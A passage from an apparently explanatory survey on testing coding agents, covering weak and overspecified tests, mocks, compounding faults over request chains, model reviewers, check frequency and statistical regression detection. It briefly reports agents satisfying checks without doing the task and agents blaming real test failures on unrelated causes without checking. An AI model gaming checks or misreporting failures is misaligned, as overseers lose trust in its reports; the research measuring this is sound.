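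Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. Tests could in principle catch the last two faults, but not most style problems.

The models had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise a patch after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, though METR told them the patches had passed tests.

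METR found little sign of overly strict tests. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and would have accepted a patch for only one of those tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that correct patches fail much more often. METR's sample is small, and a maintainer can reject a working patch for its style. Aggarwal and Hu may have overcounted, since an incorrect patch can pass a loosened test. The true share of failed patches that are correct is probably between the two results.

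### Tests that agents write

Outside benchmarks, nobody has written tests for the new behaviour in advance, so agents often write their own. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) checks such tests with an extreme mutant, which replaces the code under test with a version that does nothing. In one task, the agent must write tests for `handle_mail_rule`, which processes incoming mail in the document manager paperless-ngx, and the mutant version of the function just returns 0.

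GPT-5.4 chose a scenario in which the function had already seen every message. It asserted that the function returned 0, that the number of calls was 0 and that the mailbox still held two messages. All three assertions are true of the working function, but they are also true of the mutant. The reference tests use scenarios in which the function has to do something:

| Scenario | Working function | Function that does nothing |
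|---|---|---|
| All messages already seen | No calls, two messages remain | No calls, two messages remain |
| Unread messages to mark as read | Calls rise from 0 to 2 | Calls stay at 0 |
| Messages to delete | Mailbox shrinks from 3 to 1 | Mailbox stays at 3 |

Raghavendra and colleagues found that when leading models' tests missed a mutant, weak assertions were a recurring cause. The agents tested what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. GPT-5.4 had the highest success rate on the 90 test-writing tasks, at 44.4%. To succeed, tests had to pass the mutation check and cover all the behaviour the task called for, and models failed the second requirement more often. An empty function is an easy fault to detect, so a test that catches it may still miss a subtle one.

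A useful test also has to accept correct patches that differ from the developers' own. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, had agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches. The table shows three of the 12 configurations they compared:

| Model | Test fails on the bug and passes on the developers' patch | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
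|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The last column is a strict measure, since a task has about 133 patches on average and one wrong verdict is enough to fail it. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks for which models consistently reproduced the bug. The low acceptance of correct patches matters more in practice. If a developer used these tests to filter 100 patches, half of them correct, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would let through about 25 correct patches and at most six incorrect ones at the average rates. Claude Opus 4.8's tests, which rejected 74.1% of incorrect patches and accepted 76.5% of correct ones, would let through about 38 correct patches and at most 13 incorrect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests therefore suit a developer who can't tolerate mistakes, while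 Claude Opus 4.8's suit one who will review the patches anyway.

One test made both kinds of error. The task was to let Caddy, a web server, accept several default network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that had failed them. It also required an error when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch that had passed the official tests. The task description mentions neither point. Lu and colleagues label patches by the official tests, so flaws in those tests may explain some of the disagreements, although the researchers first removed tasks whose tests looked weak or too strict.

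### Mocks

A mock is a stand-in for something a program depends on, such as a database or a web service. It makes tests fast and repeatable, but the results are meaningful only if the mock behaves like the real thing. Suppose an agent writes a function that cancels one meeting in a recurring series, and tests it with a mock calendar that reports success for every deletion. The test passes even if the function sends the ID of the whole series.

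Coding agents add mocks more often than other contributors do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed more than 1.2 million changes from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Among the changes that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest. They identified agents from the listed authors, so the second group may include work that people did with an agent's help. They counted mocks but didn't measure how many faults the mocks hide. Li and colleagues describe a mock that hid a fault, again in the Django password task. The test replaced the program that receives the password with a mock, and it always started without an existing password variable. A faulty variant that failed when the variable was already set passed the test.

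### Training agents to write better tests

An agent that misunderstands a task may write a wrong patch and then a test with the same mistake, so the test passes and appears to confirm the patch. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *EXECCRITIC* by giving the two jobs to separate agents. A test agent reads the task and the original code and writes a test. The harness accepts the test only if it fails on the original code, and then freezes it. A repair agent writes a patch, sees the test result and can revise the patch up to five times, but cannot change the test.

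In one Django task, the program had to reject an argument of the wrong type. The first patch ran its type check only under the condition `if real_apps:`. Python treats an empty list as false, so the patch skipped the check for that input and failed a test that used it. The repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None:`, and the test passed.

This arrangement helps only if the tests are good. Tao and colleagues used Qwen-3.5-35B for both agents and measured the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

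| Who wrote the test | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no test) | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Qwen | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The project's developers (an official test) | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests written by the original Qwen made both repair agents worse. Only 22.2% of its attempts produced a test that failed before the developers' patch and passed after it. A wrong test can lead an agent to change a correct patch.

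To train the test agent, Tao and colleagues first had it imitate 5,000 recorded runs of a stronger model, which raised this share to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, then raised it to 62.2%. A test earned nothing unless it failed on the original code and passed on the developers' patch. Beyond that, the reward depended on how well the test separated up to eight other patches:

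balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches accepted + share of incorrect patches rejected).

A test scored 0.2 if its balanced accuracy was below 0.8, 0.5 if it was at least 0.8 but below 1, and 1 if it was perfect. If the eight patches included both correct and incorrect ones, a test that rejected them all would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and score only 0.2.

With both agents trained, the system solved 72.6% of tasks, up from 61.2%, though it also used more computation. The training covered only Python, and the test agent's success rate in Java was 2.4%. Stronger models gain less when one test can't cover everything a task requires. GPT-5.6's own tests raised its score from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro, where tasks have more fail-to-pass tests. Separate agents can still misread a task in the same way, especially if they run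 on the same model.

Agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task. The usual protection is to hide some tests from the agent and prevent it from editing the test files. However, hiding tests makes overspecified ones more harmful. For example, an agent that can't see the test for Django's date widget has no way to learn that the widget must return "0-0-0".

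## How missed mistakes and false alarms add up over many steps

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long jobs. If each of n requests has the same chance p of introducing a fault, and the faults are independent, all n requests succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 4.5% and 20 requests, this is 0.955²⁰, or about 40%. If checking and repairing the work after each request removes 40% of the faults, p falls to 2.7% and the probability rises to about 58%.

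False alarms add up in the same way. If a check wrongly rejects a correct step with probability f, it raises at least one false alarm in n correct steps with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A check with a 1% false alarm rate therefore interrupts about 39% of faultless 50-step runs.

| Requests or steps | No fault, at 4.5% each | No fault, after removing 40% of faults | At least one false alarm, at 1% each |
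|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 76% | 10% |
| 20 | 40% | 58% | 18% |
| 50 | 10% | 25% | 39% |
| 100 | 1% | 6% | 63% |

To interrupt no more than 5% of 50-step runs, a check needs a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step. At the 7.0% rate of Althoubi's command checks, 97% of such runs would have at least one false alarm. The 29.3% that Kekatos and colleagues measured for general temporal rules is a rate per run, so it doesn't compound over steps.

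### When faults are not independent

These formulas assume that every request has the same risk of a fault, whatever came before it, but in practice some jobs are harder than others. Suppose half of all 20-request chains have a fault rate of 1% per request and the other half 8%. The average is still 4.5%, but about 50% of the chains finish without a fault instead of 40%, because most of the faults occur in the harder half.

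*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent's chance of failure is constant for each minute of work, with work measured by how long a person would need. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete 80% of 20-minute tasks. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't settle the question, because the same pattern of success rates can come from a failure rate that falls during each task or from a mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant failure rates.

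The same step can also be harder in a longer task. Zhao gave two open models a short and a long version of a synthetic task and scored only the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower when the task had twice as many steps. Longer lists in the prompt explained the largest part of the drop.

### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a November 2026 paper by Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon, measures how faults accumulate in real code. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change the project's developers once made. Language models wrote and checked the request descriptions using the developers' tests, and the developers' patches pass every test.

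The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous one. After every request, the harness runs hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, but it doesn't tell the agent the result. Ten models attempted each chain eight times. The table shows five of them:

| Model | Chains with every test passing at the end | Chains with no fault along the way | Chains in which a passing test broke | Requests completed within the chains |
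|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

Across all ten models, agents completed 51% of chains on average, and 39% without a fault at any point. Tests that had been passing broke in 23–43% of attempts, depending on the model.

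When the agents started from the developers' code, they completed about 95% of requests. The 66–84% in the last column is lower because it covers requests inside the agents' own chains, where a request counts as incomplete if any test from an earlier request still fails. Agents introduced a new fault in 8.6% of these requests. In another 18.3%, they added no new fault but left an old one in place.

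With a constant fault rate of 3–6% per request, depending on the model, the simple arithmetic predicts the share of faultless chains to within 3 percentage points for every model. It doesn't predict how many chains end with every test passing, because that also depends on repairs. Agents later repaired only 27% of test failures, usually within one or two requests.

The models' faults were far from independent. On their first attempts, all ten models completed 46 of the chains, and none completed 44 others. If the models had failed independently, each group would be expected to contain fewer than one chain. When two models failed in the same chain, their first faults fell on the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Handing a failed request to a second model therefore helps less than one would predict from the two models' average success rates.

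One chain, from the Python library cleo, shows how a fault goes unnoticed. For request 8, GPT-5.6 had to add three decorators (labels written above a function), two of which had to register the function as a command when used alone. For request 9, it had to provide a way to combine the three on one function. Working in a new conversation, the agent saw from the project's history that the decorators were recent, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and redesigned them. All the application tests it could see passed, as did the hidden test for request 9. But a decorator used alone no longer registered anything, so two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing until the end of the chain.

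In 38.5% of first faults, as in this one, the new request's tests all passed and only earlier behaviour broke, so a check limited to the new request would have accepted the work. The agents' own tests barely helped. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

### How one mistake affects the next request

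Agents might do worse on chains of requests because their code is hard to build on, or because some of it is wrong. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta let agents retry each request until the code passed the hidden tests. The agents then attempted the next request twice, once on this verified code and once on the developers' code. Success rates were 1 point lower on the agents' code on average, with differences ranging from −3.6 to +0.8 points across eleven models. Pan and colleagues also found that verified agent code was no harder to build on.

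Unnoticed mistakes did much more damage. When five models continued from code that had just failed the hidden tests, their failure rate on the next request was on average 18 percentage points higher than when the previous request had passed. This rate counts only the new request's own tests, so the old mistake doesn't automatically raise it.

Part of the increase arose because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. To estimate how much, three of the models attempted the same requests from the developers' code:

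| Model | Failed after a passed request | Failed after an unnoticed mistake | Failed the same requests on developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The 9-to-19-point gap between the last two columns is the better estimate of the harm from the mistake itself. For Fable 5, chance could explain the gap. Starting a new conversation on the same faulty code didn't help, which suggests the problem lies in the code rather than in what the agent had read or written before.

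*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when ten agents extended software features through 2 to 10 stages, each in one continuous conversation. Agents got the new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage and 22.6% of the time after failing it. Most of the gap remained among agents working on the same stage (72.6% and 29.0%), although the agents that had failed may also have been weaker.

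In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Agents also tended to dismiss real warnings as false alarms. When the last test run in a stage failed, the agent usually blamed something that was unrelated to its change or predated it. Agents made this claim in 321 stages but first checked it against the starting code in only 23.

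Regressions were rarer than in BOBA-Bench. Only 3.3% of runs that ended with the new feature working had broken older behaviour. This figure excludes failed runs, and the tasks averaged 3.6 stages, compared with 20 requests in BOBA-Bench. *ChainSWE* (2026), which has agents fix several bugs in a row, attributes 48% of failures on later bugs to the accumulated changes rather than to the bugs themselves.

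### What a warning is worth

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether an outside warning helps. Whenever a request left a hidden test failing, the harness opened a new conversation, told the agent only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair the code before the next request. Mean chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3.

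The regression rate also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent has to relearn how the code works before repairing it.

A successful repair seems to remove the harm to later work. In tests that continued the original conversation with five models, agents failed the next request 3–12% of the time after a successful repair and 23–31% after an unsuccessful one. Some of this difference may arise because agents repair the easier mistakes, which may come before easier requests.

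More specific feedback helped more. The table shows the share of mistakes that agents repaired:

| Model | "Verification failed", once | "Verification failed", repeated after each failed repair | Failing tests named, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, same conversation | 30.0% | 53.9% after eight rounds | 46.4% |
| Kimi K3, same conversation | 29.5% | 58.7% after eight rounds | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | 16.8% | 28.8% after four rounds | 44.5% |
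| GPT-6.1 Sol, new conversation | 12.6% | 14.4% after four rounds | 37.1% |

Naming the tests once worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message within the same conversation, and better than four rounds in new conversations. However, repairs with named tests broke a passing test in about 12% of rounds, compared with 5–7% for the bare message, so the harness should rerun the earlier tests after a repair too.

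Occasional false alarms did little harm in one version of the experiment, in which the harness randomly rejected some correct submissions as well as the wrong ones in 100 chains. If it rejects one correct submission in ten, about 88% of faultless 20-request chains get at least one false alarm. Yet at that rate, completion was only 2 points lower than with accurate feedback for GPT-5.6, and no lower for GPT-6 Astra. After a false alarm, the agents typically made a harmless change and resubmitted, which took a median of six to eight model calls. They broke correct work in fewer than 2% of these rounds. When the harness rejected half of all correct submissions, completion fell by 13 points for GPT-5.6 and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which cancelled most of the benefit of the feedback.

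These agents still had the conversation in which they wrote the code. When each repair started in a new conversation, false alarms broke correct work in 3.5–11.4% of rounds at the one-in-ten rate. Completion changed by −7 to +4 points across five models, and chance could explain all the differences. A false alarm also does more harm if it stops the run or calls in a person than if it only makes an agent look again.

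### Models as reviewers

The warnings in these experiments came from hidden tests, which developers don't normally have. Cuadron and Gupta therefore tested whether a model could judge the code instead. Each of the ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct implementations of the same requests. The models could write and run their own tests, but on average they were right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

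The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models instead rejected 41–58% of the correct ones, though they were much more lenient with their own work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepted 40.4% of wrong implementations and only 41.6% of correct ones, so its approval is almost no evidence that the code is correct.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give a formula that shows what such a reviewer would do for a chain. If the agent retries until the reviewer accepts, and the attempts are independent, then

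odds of an accepted fault = odds of a fault before review × (share of wrong work accepted / share of correct work accepted).

An agent with a 4.5% fault rate has a 40% chance of completing 20 requests without a fault. Review by GPT-6 Astra would lower the fault rate to about 4.4% and raise that chance to 41%, but the agent would need an average of 2.4 attempts per request. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten reviewers, accepted 77.0% of wrong implementations and 92.2% of correct ones. Its review would lower the fault rate to 3.8% and raise the chance of 20 faultless requests to 46%, with an average of about 1.1 attempts per request. The reviewers may do better on ordinary work, because the test used only requests that an agent had failed at least once.

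### How often to check

Checking after every step catches mistakes early, but the checks themselves can cost more than the work. Zhao and colleagues calculate the best interval for an agent that checks its work every k steps and, if the check fails, goes back to the last accepted state and redoes the whole segment. Let ε be the chance of an error per step and c the cost of one check, measured in steps. Each attempt at a segment costs k + c and succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the expected cost of n steps is

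T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)ᵏ.

When errors are rare and checks are not too expensive, the cheapest interval is close to √(c/ε). For 20 steps with a 4.5% error rate, the total costs are:

| Check after every | Check costs 0.1 steps | Check costs 1 step | Check costs 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 23.0 | 41.9 | 230.4 |
| 2 steps | 23.0 | 32.9 | 131.6 |
| 4 steps | 24.6 | 30.1 | 84.2 |
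| 10 steps | 32.0 | 34.9 | 63.4 |
| 20 steps | 50.5 | 52.7 | 75.3 |

Waiting to check several steps at once makes sense only if a check takes the same time however much work it covers, as with a test suite that takes ten minutes to run after any edit. If the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it might when a person reads every change, waiting saves no time and it is best to check after every step.

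Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with an error rate of 4.9% per step. When they counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, the intervals that required the least total work, among those they tried, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula predicted. The check was a program that never made a mistake, and the agent could always go back. Retrying is less reliable in real coding work, because an agent that fails a hard request may well fail it again.

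Checks at fixed intervals can also come at the wrong moments. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks every k steps with checks triggered by learned events, such as reaching a milestone. The fixed-interval checks cost more on both benchmarks and were less accurate on WebArena, a set of web tasks that take about ten steps. On those tasks, checks every three, five or seven steps often came too early or too late.

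Human review is usually the most expensive kind of check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked eight people to supervise agents. Most disliked checking only at the end, but one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the task alone. The researchers built a model that determines when to ask for confirmation, based on how long people take to confirm, find an error, correct it and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, asking for confirmation at the times the model selected reduced task time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 people preferred it.

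A harness should run fast, accurate checks at every step, such as format validation and tests of the edited code. It should also check every action it can't undo, even if the check is slow, because the formula only covers work that can be redone. For everything else, rollback makes it safer to check less often.

Full test suites and human reviews belong at milestones, when one piece of work is finished and the next is about to build on it. In BOBA-Bench, a milestone comes after each request, which took roughly 10 to 40 model calls. Checks with many false alarms also fit better at milestones, since they have fewer chances to interrupt correct work.

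A milestone check should cover all the work so far, not just the latest part. In the *FeatureArc* tests, 273 runs passed the check on their last stage, but 69 of them (25.3%) failed when Wang and colleagues tested the whole feature.

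## Detecting regressions in the agent itself

A change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or harness can make the agent worse. Developers can't detect this by comparing a new output with a stored one, as they would in an ordinary software test, because an agent's output varies from run to run.

### Why one run of each version is not enough

Suppose an agent completes a task in 90% of runs, and a developer tests it once before an update and once after. If the update changes nothing, the agent passes the first test and fails the second 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). If the update lowers its success rate to 80%, this happens 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2). A new failure is therefore only twice as likely after a regression of this size as after a harmless update, and most of the time the regression doesn't cause a new failure.

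Tasks with mixed results are common. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the mid-range model GLM-5.1 attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

Lowering a model's temperature makes its choice of tokens less random, but even at temperature zero, repeated runs can differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs per configuration. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in success rate, and temperature zero did not reduce the variation. Small differences in how servers round numbers and group requests can change a token, and runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text. Temperature zero also lowered one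 model's average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a test at that setting may not reflect the agent that people use.

Stored runs are still useful for testing the code around the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every model response and tool result in a run. To test a change to the harness, the tool replays some of these and runs the rest live with the new code. On six recorded failures with simulated model responses, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on corrected code and harmless changes. But a recorded response can't show how the model would react to new instructions, because it was a reply to the old ones.

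### Comparing success rates

The alternative is to run each version many times and compare how often it succeeds. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a testing tool with three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, and it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the test is inconclusive. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the interval is 83% to 94%, which still includes 85%. With 180 in 200, the lower end is just above 85%, and the agent passes. It would fail if the whole interval were below 85%. When a test is inconclusive, AgentAssay leaves the release decision to a person.

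To compare two versions, the developer first chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, an acceptable miss rate and the smallest drop worth detecting. The number of runs of each version is then approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / (p_old − p_new)²,

where p_old and p_new are the success rates before and after the drop. For 5% false alarms and 10% misses, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282, if the test looks only for a decline. A fall from 90% to 80% takes 8.56 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 214 runs of each version. If the developer already knows the old success rate precisely, about 100 runs of the new version are enough.

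| Fall in success rate | Runs of the new version, if the old rate is known | Runs of each version, if neither rate is known |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 100 | 214 |
| 90% to 85% | 360 | 745 |
| 50% to 40% | 210 | 420 |
| 70% to 67% | 2,040 | 4,100 |

Small drops in an agent's performance are expensive to detect because they take many runs to measure. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 100 runs on each of 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

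AgentAssay's rule for a fail verdict detects fewer regressions than these numbers suggest. It requires the observed drop to be both statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest drop worth detecting. If that threshold is 10 points and the true drop is exactly 10, the observed drop will be below the threshold about half the time, so the test will return a fail in only about 50% of cases instead of 90%. Most of the other cases will be inconclusive. With 214 runs of each version, a drop of about 6 points is already significant, so a developer could lower the 10-point threshold.

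The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success. Testing both versions on the same tasks takes fewer runs, because differences in task difficulty affect both versions equally. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate from the SWE-bench data above that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine passes through the 500 tasks, and a 1-point difference about 36. These figures are roughly half of what the formula gives. How much results vary between runs depends on the agent and the tasks, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this variation locally before treating a small difference as real.

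Testing each task separately causes more false alarms. With 50 tasks and a 5% false alarm rate for each, 92% of harmless updates would trigger at least one. AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which tests the strongest of 50 results at a false alarm rate of 0.1% (5% divided by 50), the next at 5% divided by 49, and so on. At 0.1%, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% on one task takes about 480 runs of each version instead of 214. Averaging over all tasks avoids this problem but can hide a decline in one area. *CASPER* (2026) automates a compromise by testing groups of related cases. One group might contain all requests to cancel a single meeting in a series.

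### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

Checking for a significant difference after every run and stopping when one appears makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance of one. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in a 1947 book, allows repeated checking. After each run, it updates a score that measures how much better a success rate of 80% fits the results than a rate of 90%.

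A failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%, so it adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 to the score. A success is slightly less likely at 80%, so it subtracts 0.118, because ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118. One failure therefore outweighs almost six successes. For 5% false alarms and 10% misses, the test stops with a fail when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, and with a pass when it reaches ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. Anywhere in between, the agent runs again. Here is one possible sequence:

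| Runs | Result | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Six successes | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 7 | Failure | +0.69 | −0.01 |
| 8–10 | Three successes | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| 11–12 | Two failures | +1.39 | 1.02 |
| 13–16 | Four successes | −0.47 | 0.55 |
| 17–18 | Two failures | +1.39 | 1.93 |
| 19–20 | Two successes | −0.24 | 1.70 |
| 21 | Failure | +0.69 | 2.39 |
| 22 | Success | −0.12 | 2.27 |
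| 23 | Failure | +0.69 | 2.97: fail |

Five failures in a row would also fail the agent, and 20 successes in a row would pass it. On average, the test takes about 54 runs if the true success rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test. (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from the paper's own formula.) If the true rate is about 85%, the average is about 80 runs, and some tests take much longer. Bhardwaj recommends a limit of 30 runs for routine checks, which would leave many tests of 90% against 80% inconclusive.

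The test also depends on the 90% being right. A developer who estimated it from 50 runs could be wrong by several points, and the test might then report a regression that never happened.

In AgentAssay's main comparison, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 used by the fixed-size test. However, the agents succeeded in every run, which let the test reach a pass as early as possible. For an agent that fails one run in ten, the reduction would be closer to half.

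### Comparing behaviour as well as success

AgentAssay can also compare how two versions work. It reduces each run to a fingerprint of 14 numbers, which include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions:

T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × dᵀS⁻¹d.

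Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, d is the difference between the average fingerprints, and S describes how much the numbers in a fingerprint normally vary and how they vary together. A small change in a number that is usually stable can therefore count for more than a large change in one that always fluctuates.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, at a total cost of $227. In the comparison of methods, fingerprints had a detection rate of 86%, while tests of the success rate had 0%. However, Bhardwaj introduced no regressions and the success rate stayed at 100%, so the success rate tests had no decline to find. Fingerprints detected differences in behaviour that may have been harmless, so the comparison doesn't show that they are better at detecting regressions.

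The full version of AgentAssay reached 94% by analysing stored runs, with no new ones. This isn't possible when testing an update because, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, the new version has to run before anyone can compare it with the old one. The trials were also short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, so the results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

Differences in behaviour can matter even if the success rate doesn't change. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong et al., 2026) describes a SWE-bench task that Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, solved in 10 steps without a failed action, while OpenCode, using GLM-5, solved it in 49 steps with repeated failures. Both runs count as successes. If an update made an agent work in the second way instead of the first, its users would wait longer and pay more, and a fingerprint could reveal this. But the fingerprint would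 also change if the agent started testing its work more thoroughly, so someone has to look at the runs to decide whether the change is a regression.

### Running fewer tasks

Developers can also save money by running only part of a benchmark. The evaluation software for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, can limit a run to a random sample of tasks, but a small sample may contain too many easy or hard ones. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead groups tasks by whether the agent passed, failed or had mixed results in earlier runs, and takes the same proportion from each group.

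Within each group, the method selects the tasks on which the agent behaved most typically. It first removes phrases that reveal the outcome, such as "tests passed", from the records of earlier runs. It then converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and selects the tasks whose embeddings are closest to the centre of their group.

Ayyad and colleagues evaluated the method on 31,779 recorded runs. With a tenth of the tasks, the median gap between the success rate on the subset and on the full benchmark was below 5%, and token use fell by about 90%. Grouping tasks by earlier results lowered the median error by 31–51% compared with random selection. Choosing typical tasks from each group lowered the average error by only another 3–11%, but the largest error was 38–46% lower than with an unlucky random draw from the same groups. An error of a few points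 could still hide a small regression, so such a subset is best for frequent checks for large drops.

*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) looks for tasks that are informative even when an agent attempts them only once. Conn used recorded runs of 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks. For each task, Conn repeatedly drew one run per combination and measured how well the results correlated with scores on the whole benchmark. When patches received partial credit for the share of required tests they fixed, only 22 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 95% of the draws. With pass-or-fail scoring, only 11 did.

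Conn also advises developers to measure the old version's results in the harness they use. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, changing only the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points. The old version has to succeed at a task some of the time, because a task it always fails can't reveal a regression.

In a case study, Conn used a small set of tasks to improve the instructions for an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna. The 13 evaluations cost $27.86 in total. The cost of an evaluation fell from $4.18 for the first version to $1.75 for the final one, a statistically significant difference. The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but the test was too small to rule out chance as the explanation.

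### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Changes to the harness can cause regressions even if the model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the model fixed to one copy of Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, making 3,500 runs in total.

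The success rate averaged 30.5% and did not improve significantly over the 35 releases. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest, which Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe as nearly double. The initial prompt grew by about 8%, and the agent called the model 18% more often. These increases compound because each call includes the whole conversation so far.

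A hundred runs per release are too few to judge most individual updates. The two attempts at a task had the same result 87.7% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release's success rate. With a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, a test could detect only differences of about 10 points or more between two releases. The success rates ranged from 23% to 39%, a wider spread than chance alone would usually produce, so some releases were probably better than others.

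Some changes in token use were much clearer. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and had the same success rate, 26%, but used 52% more tokens per task. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool results to the model. Version 0.3.0 used 131% more tokens than version 0.2.3, although its success rate was also higher (33% compared with 26%).

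Every degradation that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented had passed the project's automated checks. The project had hundreds of tests, but none measured the agent's success rate, token use or number of tool calls. Comparing token use on a few dozen fixed tasks before each release would probably have revealed both increases. The study covers only one harness and one model, so the effects may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

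### Three changes to Claude Code

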